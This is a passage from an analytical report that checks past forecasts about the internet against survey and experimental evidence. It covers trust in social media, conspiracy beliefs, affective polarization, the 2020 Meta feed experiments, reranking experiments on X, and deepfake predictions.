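The resolvable forecast given earlier as an example required a rise of at least five points, and the published figures show a rise of four. But the 2016 figure covers only adults who used the internet, while the later figures cover all adults. People who were offline in 2016 probably trusted social media less, so the rise might have been five points or more if the 2016 figure had also covered all adults.

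Republicans account for most of the change in between. Their trust in social media was lowest, at 19%, in June 2021, a few months after Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts. It was 45% in March 2025, after he returned to both platforms and to the presidency, and 37% six months later. Democrats' trust stayed between 30% and 43% throughout. Many people may have answered based on whether they thought the platforms were on their side.

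The gap in trust between national news organisations and social media sites also narrowed, from 42 points in 2016 to 24 in 2026, mainly because trust in the news fell. Among Republicans under 30 it was only seven points in 2026, with 54% trusting national news organisations and 47% trusting social media. Trust in social media varied more by age than by party. Among all adults under 30, 52% trusted information from social media, compared with 25% of those aged 65 and over.

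The 2016 question also covered practical dealings such as shopping, where people's behaviour changed much more. According to the US Census Bureau, online sales rose from about 8% of American retail sales in 2016 to about 16% in 2025. In household surveys by the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the share of households with a bank account that mainly used a mobile phone to access it rose from 9.5% in 2015 to 48.3% in 2023.

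Some of the 2016 respondents pointed out that people may use online services because they have little choice, so a better measure of trust is whether worry stops people from doing things online. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked households whether concerns about privacy or security had held them back from activities such as online banking and shopping. The share that said yes fell from 45% in 2015 to 33% in 2017. These surveys cover only the start of the decade, but the drop suggests that some of the growth in use came from greater confidence. So trust in online dealings probably rose, while trust in information on social media rose slightly at most and trust in the news fell or stayed low.

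### Belief in conspiracy theories

Forecasts that the internet would make people more gullible are hard to check, because few pollsters asked about false beliefs before social media existed. Uscinski and colleagues searched the largest archive of American polls for questions about conspiracy theories, added questions from academic studies, and asked new samples the same questions, word for word, mostly in 2020 and 2021. By their count, seven of the 46 conspiracy theories and related false claims gained believers, 17 lost them and 22 showed no significant change.

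| Belief | First poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person was behind President Kennedy's assassination | 50% (1966) | 56% (2021) |
| The US government faked the Moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% (2021) |
| The billionaire George Soros is plotting to control the world | 19% (2011) | 26% (2021) |
| The government is hiding evidence of UFOs or alien visits | 49% (1996) | 50% (2021) |
| US officials planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 | 19% (2011) | 19% (2021) |
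| Global warming is a hoax | 37% (2013) | 19% (2021) |
| Martin Luther King's assassination was part of a larger conspiracy | 59% (1981) | 33% (2021) |
| Ronald Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to delay the release of American hostages | 43% (1991) | 12% (2021) |

Uscinski and colleagues looked closely at conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and at QAnon, both of which journalists had described as spreading fast. Belief that powerful people had created and released the virus on purpose was 31% in March 2020, 27% that June and 29% in May 2021. Belief that the vaccines were a way to install tracking devices, or that Bill Gates was behind the pandemic, fell. Only the belief that officials had exaggerated the number of deaths grew, from 29% to 36%. QAnon followers believed that a government insider was sending secret messages about Trump's fight against a ring of child traffickers. The share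 of Americans who called themselves believers was 5% in 2019 and 6% in 2021, a difference too small to be significant.

The main weakness of this evidence is that pollsters ask about a theory when it is in the news. Most people have forgotten it by the time anyone repeats the question, so support tends to fall even if the public is as ready as ever to believe the next theory. To test for this, Uscinski and colleagues checked whether newer theories start out with more believers than older ones did, and found that they start out with fewer. But the test is not conclusive, because pollsters in earlier decades asked about only a few famous theories, which were probably unusually popular.

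Many of the comparisons also cover too short a time to test the early forecasts. Uscinski and colleagues repeated 37 questions on topics other than COVID-19 and QAnon, but pollsters had first asked 15 of them in 2019 or 2020. Only ten date from before 2010, all from between 1966 and 1996, so only these span the arrival of the web. Belief rose on two of these, stayed the same on two and fell on six. Most of the six concerned events that had faded from the news, such as the trial of O.J. Simpson.

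General questions about conspiracies avoid the problem of topics fading from public attention. Eight American surveys between October 2012 and May 2021 asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with four statements about secret groups controlling events. The average rose by 0.17 between 2012 and 2016, and later averages were level with 2012 or below it. People suspected an average of 2.56 groups of working in secret against everyone else in 2012 and 2.70 in 2020, which was not a significant rise.

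Results in Europe were similar over a shorter period. Uscinski and colleagues asked about up to six conspiracy theories in Germany, Britain, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden in 2016 and again in 2018. Belief rose in one of 35 comparisons (Holocaust denial in Sweden, from 1% to 3%), fell in seven and did not change significantly in the other 27.

Later research followed the same people over time. PsyPost's *The surprising dynamics of conspiracy theory beliefs* reports on a study of people in Australia and New Zealand over six months of the pandemic's second year, when opposition to the two governments was growing. Average belief did not increase, and for each theory, the great majority of people never agreed with it. The study's paper, *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, also reviews earlier research, including a study by Romer and Jamieson of three COVID-19 theories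 in the spring and summer of 2020. The review describes a slight increase in average belief, while Uscinski and colleagues had described the same results as stable. Both descriptions are plausible because the changes were small and covered only a few months.

Some false beliefs have spread. The share of Americans who told Gallup that vaccines cause autism in children rose from 6% in 2015 to 10% in 2019 and 13% in 2024, when about half of the public was unsure. The best evidence that misleading stories reached a large audience also concerns vaccines. An average over dozens of theories can hide an important exception, so a forecast about vaccines should be checked against repeated surveys on vaccines specifically.

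### Worry about falsehood

People are much more worried than these trends would suggest. Uscinski and colleagues cite polls on how Americans think other people's beliefs have changed. In these polls, 73% thought conspiracy theories were "out of control", 59% thought people were more likely to believe them than 25 years before, and 77% blamed social media and the internet.

In August 2025, 42% of American adults said they often or extremely often came across news they thought was inaccurate, according to Pew Research Center's *Many Americans say they often come across inaccurate news* (2025). Another 48% said they sometimes did, and 51% generally found it difficult to work out what was true. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they often saw inaccurate news (48% versus 38%) and that it was hard to know what was true (56% versus 45%).

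These answers don't measure how much false news people see. Only about 16% of American adults visited an untrustworthy website around the 2024 election. News "they think is inaccurate" includes accurate reports that a reader rejects, and someone who believes a conspiracy theory will reject many of them. It also includes honest mistakes and false headlines that people scroll past without clicking. Among those who often saw news they thought was inaccurate, 59% found it hard to know what was true, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never saw such news. The survey cannot show whether seeing such news causes the difficulty or the difficulty causes people to think more news is inaccurate.

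Worry is high in other countries too. In 2025 Pew Research Center found that a median of about seven in ten adults across 25 countries regarded the spread of false information online as a major threat to their country. In the *Digital News Report*, the share of respondents concerned about what was real and what was fake online rose only slightly, from 54% in 2018 to 58% in 2025, though the later survey covered more countries. A prediction that people would worry more about falsehoods has held up better than one that they would become more likely to believe them, at least for conspiracy theories.

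### Affective polarization

The longest record of how Americans feel about the two parties comes from the American National Election Studies, academic surveys of voters around national elections. Since 1978, voters have rated both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2022), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, calculated that the average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 points higher than the other in 1978 and 56.3 points higher in 2020. The gap doubled mostly because people came to dislike the other party. Ratings of people's own party stayed around 70, while ratings of the other party fell from the high 40s to about 20.

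Part of the recent rise may come from a change in method. The surveys once relied on home interviews, but in 2020 most respondents answered online, where people tend to report colder feelings than they do in person. Tyler and Iyengar found in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* that this change had artificially raised the estimates. The change cannot explain why the gap grew in the decades when interviewers still visited nearly everyone.

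Results differed in other countries. Boxell and colleagues used election surveys from 12 wealthy democracies over about 40 years. In countries with several parties, they compared people's ratings of their own party with a weighted average of their ratings of the others. They then fitted a straight line to each country's results.

| Long-run trend in affective polarization | Countries |
|---|---|
| Largest rise | United States |
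| Smaller rise | Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada, New Zealand |
| Fall | Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden, Germany |

Internet use spread in all 12 countries, so it alone cannot explain why half of them became less polarized, though its effect may have differed between countries. A straight-line trend can also hide a recent reversal. A country where hostility fell in the 1980s and 1990s and rose after 2010 could still show an overall fall, even though a forecast made in 2004 concerns only the later years.

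*American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective* (Gidron, Adams and Horne, 2020) compares the United States with 19 other Western publics over about 25 years, a shorter period that fits the internet era better. Dislike of political opponents had grown faster among Americans since the mid-1990s than in most of the other countries, but its level was not extreme. Polarization tended to be stronger where unemployment and inequality were high, and where political leaders clashed over cultural matters such as immigration. These results fit the findings of Boxell and colleagues on the American trend, and correct the impression that Americans dislike their opponents more than anyone else does. A high level of hostility in a country does not mean that there was a rise to forecast.

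In the United States, polarization grew most among the people who used the internet least. In a 2017 paper, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined eight measures of polarization, including the gap in feelings towards the parties, into an index. The index and seven of the eight measures rose more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older Americans were much less likely to use the internet or social media. Forecasters who blamed the internet would have expected the opposite. The internet could still have affected older people indirectly, for instance if politicians and television channels copied the tone of online debate. Comparing age groups can't settle whether it did, which would take experiments that change what people see.

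## Experiments on whether platforms polarize or misinform

Several of the old forecasts were about causes. According to the 2004 statement on filtering, the internet would further polarize politics, and almost half of the experts who answered in 2019 thought that people's use of technology would weaken democracy. Repeated surveys can show that Americans came to dislike the other party more, but not why. Partisan cable television spread during the same decades as the internet, and nobody can observe the same country over the same years without the internet. Comparing heavy and light users of social media doesn't isolate its effect either, because people who already feel strongly about politics may seek out more of it online.

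A randomised experiment avoids this problem by leaving the choice to chance. If researchers pick at random which of 20,000 people give up Facebook, the two groups will be closely alike in age, party and temperament. Any later difference too large to be luck must then come from giving up Facebook. The result applies only to that change, those people and that period, so an experiment can test only part of a forecast about a whole society.

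Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. For comparison, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. In the same data, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties grew by about 0.7 points a year on the 100-point thermometer, so an effect of 0.03 SD is roughly one point.

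### Leaving Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists recruited participants through advertisements shown to 1.9 million Facebook users. After 2,897 people had completed a first survey, the economists paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

The people who left became less polarized on the economists' overall index. Their polarization on political issues fell by 0.10 SD. Their affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. They also knew less about the news.

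Allcott and a larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the project with Meta that produced the data on ideological segregation described earlier. Meta funded the research and its employees helped run it, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. The academics took no pay for the work, though several had past financial ties to Meta, such as grants or consulting.

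Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and the main sample was 19,857 people who used the site for more than 15 minutes a day. A parallel experiment included 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. They offered everyone else $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups went through the same procedure and differed only in the next five weeks. In those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the $150 group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% before the experiment.

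Allcott and colleagues estimated that affective polarization was 0.031 SD lower among people who left Facebook and 0.030 SD lower among people who left Instagram. Neither result met their preset significance threshold, which was strict because they were testing many outcomes. For Facebook, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) ran from a fall of 0.062 SD to no change. Polarization on issues barely changed, and the data ruled out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. The study did not replicate the 0.10 SD effect found in 2018. Allcott and colleagues suggested that this might be because people encounter politics from many sources during a presidential election, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

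People who left Facebook were 0.098 SD worse at telling real news events from invented ones, a statistically significant difference. They were 0.042 SD better at telling true statements from false ones circulating at the time, but this difference was not statistically significant. For example, they were less likely to believe that millions of ballots in the election were fraudulent. Both effects are small compared with the gap between college graduates and other people, which was more than 0.5 SD on each test. Facebook probably made its users slightly better informed about the news, but it may also have made them slightly more likely to believe falsehoods.

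Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on turnout or on whether people thought the election legitimate. The only politically important effect it may have had was to reduce reported support for Donald Trump, by an amount equal to 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote in the sample. That would matter in a close state, but the result narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance, and the change in people's opinion of Trump was too small to explain it.

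### Changing what the feed shows

Experiments in which people leave a platform can't show which part of it matters, because they remove everything at once. From 24 September to 23 December, two other experiments in the 2020 project changed the feeds of people who stayed on Facebook.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, newest posts first, for random groups within samples of more than 23,000 Facebook users and more than 21,000 Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. After three months, the researchers detected no effect on affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

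Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the echo chamber. They first measured what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 14.7% from the other side. But only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

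The researchers moved all posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the 23,377 participants. Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% for the other half. Most of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources, and the share from the opposing side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. But participants whose feeds were changed were more likely than those with ordinary feeds to react to or share the like-minded posts they did see.

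Participants' attitudes did not change measurably. On seven of the eight main measures, including affective polarization and belief in false claims about the election, the estimated effect was 0.03 SD or less. None of the 272 estimates for particular groups, such as conservatives or people with little digital experience, was significant.

Other experiments in the project gave similar results. Princeton University's public policy school reported that the researchers removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds and detected no effect on beliefs or opinions (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In a Cato Institute brief, members of the team concluded that political advertising on Facebook and Instagram had at most a minimal impact on political outcomes in 2020.

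### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment comparing the chronological and ordinary feeds. Meta called these changes "break-glass" measures and meant them to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. The paper by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did not report them, so readers could mistake the experiment's ordinary feed for Facebook's normal one.

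Using a separate Meta dataset of news link views, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after 3 November, for more than half of the experiment. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of this difference.

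A rough calculation suggests that the measures cannot account for the whole difference between the feeds. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ordinary feed would have had 59. If the measures caused a 24% drop throughout the experiment, the ordinary feed would have had 78 without them, which is still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and because Bagchi and colleagues could not separate the effect of the measures from that of other events after the election.

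Guess, Malhotra and colleagues had already written in their paper that the results might differ with another ranking system. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes a newspaper report in which Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about what it did during the study. Meta and its research partners also said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. The journal's editors saw no need for a correction but wanted people who cited the paper before the 2024 election to know the context.

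The written caveat does not fully answer the objection, because it concerned other ranking systems and readers could not have known that the system changed halfway through the experiment. The objection is most serious for the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed. Nobody knows whether a comparison with the normal feed would also have revealed an effect on polarization.

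This problem affects the two other main experiments less. In the test of like-minded sources, both groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency measures applied to both. In the deactivation experiment, Meta restored people's accounts on 4 November, when the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured had only just begun. If the emergency measures caused the drop, a platform can quickly reduce how much misinformation its users see, and Meta chose to do so only temporarily.

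### Experiments on X

Researchers later ran experiments without a platform's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they read. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and up other people's.

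People who saw less of this content felt about two points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more felt about two points cooler, according to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works. In the American surveys described earlier, ratings of the other party fell by about 0.65 points a year between 1978 and 2020, so two points is about three years of change. The ten-day experiment was too short to show whether the effect would last or grow.

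*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the algorithm as X itself ran it in 2023. Users could then choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that also included posts from other accounts. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on one feed or the other, picked at random, for about seven weeks. Because 76% had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one, the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

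Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect, and neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

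To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues collected the posts that some participants saw. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more conservative posts, but only 3% more liberal posts. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing after returning to the chronological feed. This may be why switching the algorithm off did little.

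This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may have responded differently from other users. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the algorithm could push the two parties' opinions further apart without making their supporters dislike each other more.

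### Why the results differ

The table lists the estimated effect of each experiment on affective polarization.

| Experiment | Platform and year | Participants | Length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the platform | Facebook, 2018 | 2,897 | 4 weeks | 0.06 SD lower, not significant |
| Leaving the platform | Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 5 weeks | 0.03 SD lower, not significant |
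| Leaving the platform | Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 5 weeks | 0.03 SD lower, not significant |
| Chronological feed | Facebook, 2020 | over 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Fewer like-minded sources | Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Hostile posts moved up or down | X, 2024 | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points colder or warmer towards the other party |
| Algorithm switched on or off | X, 2023 | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |

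The only clear effect on affective polarization came from the smallest and shortest experiment, so which posts the researchers moved probably matters most. Piccardi and colleagues moved the posts most likely to make people angry at the other side. Nyhan and colleagues moved posts according to who had shared them. Most of those posts had nothing to do with politics, and the share of uncivil content in people's feeds fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. Forecasters who blamed polarization on exposure to like-minded people may have picked the wrong feature of social media. Jamais Cascio's 2008 warning that seeing more of one's "enemies" increases hostility better fits the result Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

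The platforms also differ in how much of their content is political. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, though the two teams used different methods to identify political posts. The same change to a feed can therefore alter far more political content on X. The owner's choices also matter, and a company can change its algorithm without telling anyone.

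The effect of an experiment's timing is harder to judge. Allcott and colleagues thought a presidential election might mask the effect of one platform, but Piccardi and colleagues found an effect during a presidential campaign. Effects on behaviour may vary even from month to month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study, estimates that a chronological feed would increase engagement in about a third of months, whereas participants in the field experiments used the platforms less with such a feed.

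### Established and emerging democracies

Nearly all of these experiments took place in the United States. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) is broader, covering 496 articles published before mid-September 2021. It classifies the reported links between digital media and politics as good or bad for democracy.

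Most studies linked digital media use to more political participation, which the reviewers counted as good. Most also linked digital media use to lower trust in institutions and to more polarization, hate and populism. Good effects appeared mostly in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and bad effects mostly in Europe and the United States. The same effect can also mean different things in different countries. Wider access to the uncensored internet reduced trust in authoritarian governments in Asia, and in Malaysia internet access reduced support for an authoritarian, populist government. A forecast that the internet would weaken democracy might therefore be right about only some countries.

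The review is weaker evidence than its number of articles suggests. Only 24 of the articles used methods that can identify causes, though their findings mostly agreed with the rest. The reviewers counted the direction of effects but could not combine their sizes, so tiny and large links counted equally. They found few reports of no effect, perhaps because researchers seldom publish them. The large null results from the 2020 project appeared only after the review.

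Some field experiments in the review also had conflicting results. In one, people who saw opposing views on Twitter became more polarized. In a two-month experiment on Facebook, people who saw news from opposing outlets felt less hostile to the other side. Reading the other side's news may have a different effect from reading its supporters' opinions. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues warned against applying findings from one political setting, such as the United States, to others.

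### What short experiments on individuals cannot show

The most serious limit of these experiments is their short duration. If Facebook had caused the entire American rise in affective polarization of 0.021 SD a year, and five weeks off it reversed five weeks of that rise, polarization would fall by 0.002 SD. The confidence interval in the 2020 deactivation experiment was about 30 times as wide as that, so the researchers would almost certainly have missed the effect. Tom Cunningham, in the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, similarly concluded that the experiments on Facebook's feed were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to polarization, though he saw other reasons to doubt that it had.

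The experiments are much better evidence against fast effects than against slow ones. If Facebook kept people hostile only while they used it, leaving should have calmed them within weeks. The 2020 results limit such an effect to about 0.06 SD, or about 7% of the rise since 1978. Forecasters who expected the effects to build up slowly could still be right.

Most participants had also used the platforms for years. If the harm came early, for instance when an algorithm first led them to new accounts, a later change to the feed might not undo it. Nyhan and colleagues found that their results did not depend on how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against early harm, but they did not study new users. For ethical reasons, they also reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and an increase might have had a stronger effect.

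An experiment on individuals also leaves the rest of society unchanged. People who give up Facebook still have friends who use it, watch news programmes that report on it and vote for politicians who campaign on it. If Facebook makes politicians harsher, both groups will hear the harsher speeches, so the difference between the groups will not include that effect. An experiment could also overstate Facebook's harm. If everyone left Facebook, people might find other sources of news or know less.

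Averages can also miss effects on the small minority who see most of the false content, and a sample of volunteers may contain few of them. The 2020 deactivation experiment ended on election day, so it did not cover what people saw online between the vote and the attack on the Capitol.

Some researchers study effects on whole populations by comparing places or periods in which access to the internet or social media differed for reasons unrelated to politics. Several such studies in the review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues linked internet use to more support for far-right parties in Europe. One found that social media increased xenophobic violence in Russia, but only in areas where nationalist feeling was already strong. These studies can capture effects that spread from person to person and build up over years. But without random assignment, their conclusions depend on the assumption that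 the places would otherwise have developed in the same way, which nobody can check directly.

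## The forecasts scored one by one

Experiments help test forecasts about causes. Most forecasts also claimed that something would change, and the browsing records and repeated surveys test those claims better. The table gives verdicts on 14 forecasts, ten from the Pew–Elon canvassings, three from Gartner, and one from the 2018 deepfake bet. The verdicts on the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are provisional.

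| Source | Asked | Horizon | Leading answer | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew–Elon | 2004 | 2014 | 37% disagreed that people would filter out opposing views and that this would polarize politics | Filtering by most people is doubtful; hostility between parties rose in the US | Mixed |
| Pew–Elon | 2007–08 | 2020 | 56% disagreed that the internet would make people more tolerant | Americans grew colder towards the other party | Held up |
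| Pew–Elon | 2009–10 | 2020 | 81% thought internet use would make people smarter | No agreed measure exists | Cannot be resolved |
| Pew–Elon | 2009–10 | 2020 | 72% expected more efficient and responsive institutions | Change was slow and uneven | Mixed |
| Pew–Elon | 2009–10 | 2020 | 85% expected the internet to be good for their own relationships | Nobody asked them again | Cannot be resolved |
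| Pew–Elon | 2016 | 2026 | 42% expected no major change in the tone of online debate | No measure matches the question | Cannot be resolved |
| Pew–Elon | 2016 | 2026 | 48% expected trust in online interactions to grow | Up for shopping, flat for social media, down for online information in general | Mixed |
| Gartner | 2017 | 2022 | Most people in mature economies will consume more false than true information | Unreliable sites made up a small share of people's news | Failed |
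| Gartner | 2017 | 2020 | AI will create fakes faster than it can detect them, which will cause distrust | Detectors lagged behind; a link to distrust is doubtful | Held up on detection |
| Gartner | 2017 | 2020 | A major country will legislate against false information | China restricted falsified media in 2019 | Held up |
| Pew–Elon | 2017 | 2027 | 51% expected that the information environment would not improve | Fewer visits to unreliable sites, but more AI fakes | Provisional: mixed so far |
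| Bettors | 2018 | End of 2018 | None; people bet on both sides | No deepfake of a candidate is known to have passed two million views | "No" side won |
| Pew–Elon | 2019 | 2030 | 49% expected technology to weaken democracy | Effects differ between countries | Provisional: unclear |
| Pew–Elon | 2019 | 2030 | 84% expected significant social and civic innovation | Almost any new civic project would count | Provisional: almost certain to hold up |

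This section leaves out some forecasts because the available evidence does not measure what they predicted. They include the 2004 statements on extreme groups and on trust between people, and the 2013–14 question about how people would get and share content in 2025.

### Why few canvassing questions have a clear verdict

Seven of the canvassing forecasts are due, and only the one on tolerance has a clear verdict. The majority had an easy task because the statement combined several sweeping claims, and anyone who doubted one of them could reject the whole. The growing hostility between American parties counts against the statement, but tolerance did not fall in every respect. Christine Boese, who had disagreed with the statement, told Vogels and colleagues in 2020 that acceptance of once-fringe behaviour, such as gay marriage, had also grown.

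The prediction that people would become smarter has no such evidence for or against it. Vogels and colleagues cited a 2019 research overview that partly supported both Nicholas Carr, who warned that the internet harms concentration, and Jamais Cascio, who argued that it lets people go beyond what they have learned. In the 2009–10 canvassing, Alex Halavais of the Association of Internet Researchers called the question flawed because he thought Google would make intelligence different. He expected people to value the ability to find information quickly more than the ability to remember it. If he was right, an IQ test from before the internet would be a poor way to score the forecast.

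The vote on institutions is also flawed because many respondents ignored the date. Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future*, reported that many of those who chose "change" were unsure that drastic change would come by 2020. Matthew Allen of Curtin University in Australia thought institutions would change, but perhaps over more than ten years. The 72% therefore includes people who expected the change later, and judging their votes against 2020 tests a forecast they did not make. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council told Vogels and colleagues in 2020 that he was surprised by how slowly organisations had changed and thought they needed another ten years.

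The question on tone combined things that could change in opposite directions, such as harassment and distrust, and the organisers did not define "major change". The 42% who expected no major change were not necessarily neutral, because a respondent who thought the tone was already terrible could also choose that answer. *The Future of Free Speech, Trolls, Anonymity and Fake News Online* (Rainie, Anderson and Albright, 2017) summarised much of the reasoning under the phrase "Things will stay bad".

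### Trust in what?

The 2016 question combined several kinds of trust. Trust in online shopping and banking probably rose, while trust in information from social media barely changed in Pew Research Center's surveys. Trust in online information in general seems to have fallen. In *Trust in online information*, Jeffrey Cole, director of the Center for the Digital Future at the University of Southern California, reports that 58% of American internet users in the centre's first survey said most or all online information was reliable. The share was 40% in 2009, stayed fairly steady until 2016 and fell to 25% by 2020. Cole wrote in October 2024 that it had stayed at that level since. The share has clearly fallen since 2016, but the size of the fall is uncertain because some of the figures for the years in between conflict.

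This result is compatible with Pew's, because someone can trust posts from the accounts they follow and still think that most of the internet is unreliable. Even the growth in shopping may not reflect more trust. In an answer to the 2016 question published by Pew Research Center, one respondent said that people "don't trust anyone, but do it anyway", and pointed out that they kept using credit cards and passwords although criminals leaked them daily.

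The 48% who expected trust to grow were therefore probably right about shopping, wrong about online information in general, and close to wrong about social media. Trust in the news fell or stayed the same, depending on the pollster, but the question was not about news organisations. The verdict on this forecast depends on which measure is used.

### Filtering and polarization

The 2004 statement joined two predictions that came out differently. Most people do not seem to have filtered out opposing views, judging by what they saw on Twitter in 2016 and on Facebook in 2020. This evidence is from after the 2014 horizon, and platform data on which news stories people saw are less reassuring. The second prediction was about polarization, which did rise in the United States.

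The 37% who disagreed were right if the statement counts as true only when all its parts are true. Judged on polarization alone, the 32% who agreed were right about the United States, but the answer differs elsewhere. Nigel Jackson of Bournemouth University wrote in the answers collected by Elon University that people in Britain were becoming less partisan. Affective polarization in Britain did fall over the four decades to 2020, though the long-run trend could hide a recent rise.

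The statement also blamed filtering on the internet for the polarization. Mike O'Brien of The Aerospace Corporation expected "no real increase in polarization traceable to the Internet specifically". He may still be right. The comparison of age groups and the experiments gave little sign of a large effect, though neither can rule out a slow one. Another respondent expected television to remain a major influence on consensus, which fits Boese's later view that cable news shared the blame.

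### False information, fakes and the date of the verdict

Gartner's forecast that false information would outweigh true information failed on any definition narrow enough to be useful. Its prediction about detection has held up past the date it covered. *‘We are outgunned’* (2019), a news story reprinted by ISPR, takes its title from a quote by researchers who were trying to detect deepfakes a year before Facebook's contest ended. Some later detectors looked for the slight changes in skin colour that a heartbeat causes. In May 2025 the security specialist Schneier pointed to research showing that deepfakes could now contain these changes, and he expected forgers to copy whatever detectors looked for next.

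Gartner also predicted that the gap would cause distrust. Americans' trust in information from social media fell in 2019 but later recovered, even though detectors continued to struggle. The prediction is therefore mixed under a strict standard that requires both halves to come true.

Gartner's third prediction came true when a government passed a law, but Gartner did not predict that such laws would work. The American Prospect reports that most American state laws on political deepfakes require disclosure but do not limit the use of deepfakes. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, doubts that lawmakers can keep up with the technology.

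The deepfake bet is the easiest forecast to settle, but its result depends on its narrow terms. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* describes a video edited to speed up the journalist Jim Acosta's arm movements. The video misled people for political ends, but the editor had not used AI and Acosta was not a candidate. A bet on any doctored political video would have been much easier to win.

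The date matters as much. Tim Hwang, one of the bettors, wrote after the midterms in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (2018) that he was betting deepfakes would not play a significant part in the 2020 elections either. He was right again. But in 2020 a scientist named Turek told NPR that making a convincing fake might become very easy within a few years, and it did.

By then some people had already declared the threat over. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disputes the view of Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, that deepfakes were the "dog that never barked" because nobody would be fooled by something so familiar. Giles was right about 2020, but that verdict does not apply to later elections. The Republican committee's 2026 deepfake of a Democratic Senate candidate might have settled the 2018 bet, depending on how many people saw it and whether its tiny label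 counts as debunking.

More deepfakes have not necessarily meant more deception. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined the uses of AI that *WIRED* had collected from 2024 elections and found that half were not deceptive. Forecasts that deepfakes would enter politics eventually came true, but forecasts that deepfakes would decide elections still lack good evidence.

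### The Brier scores

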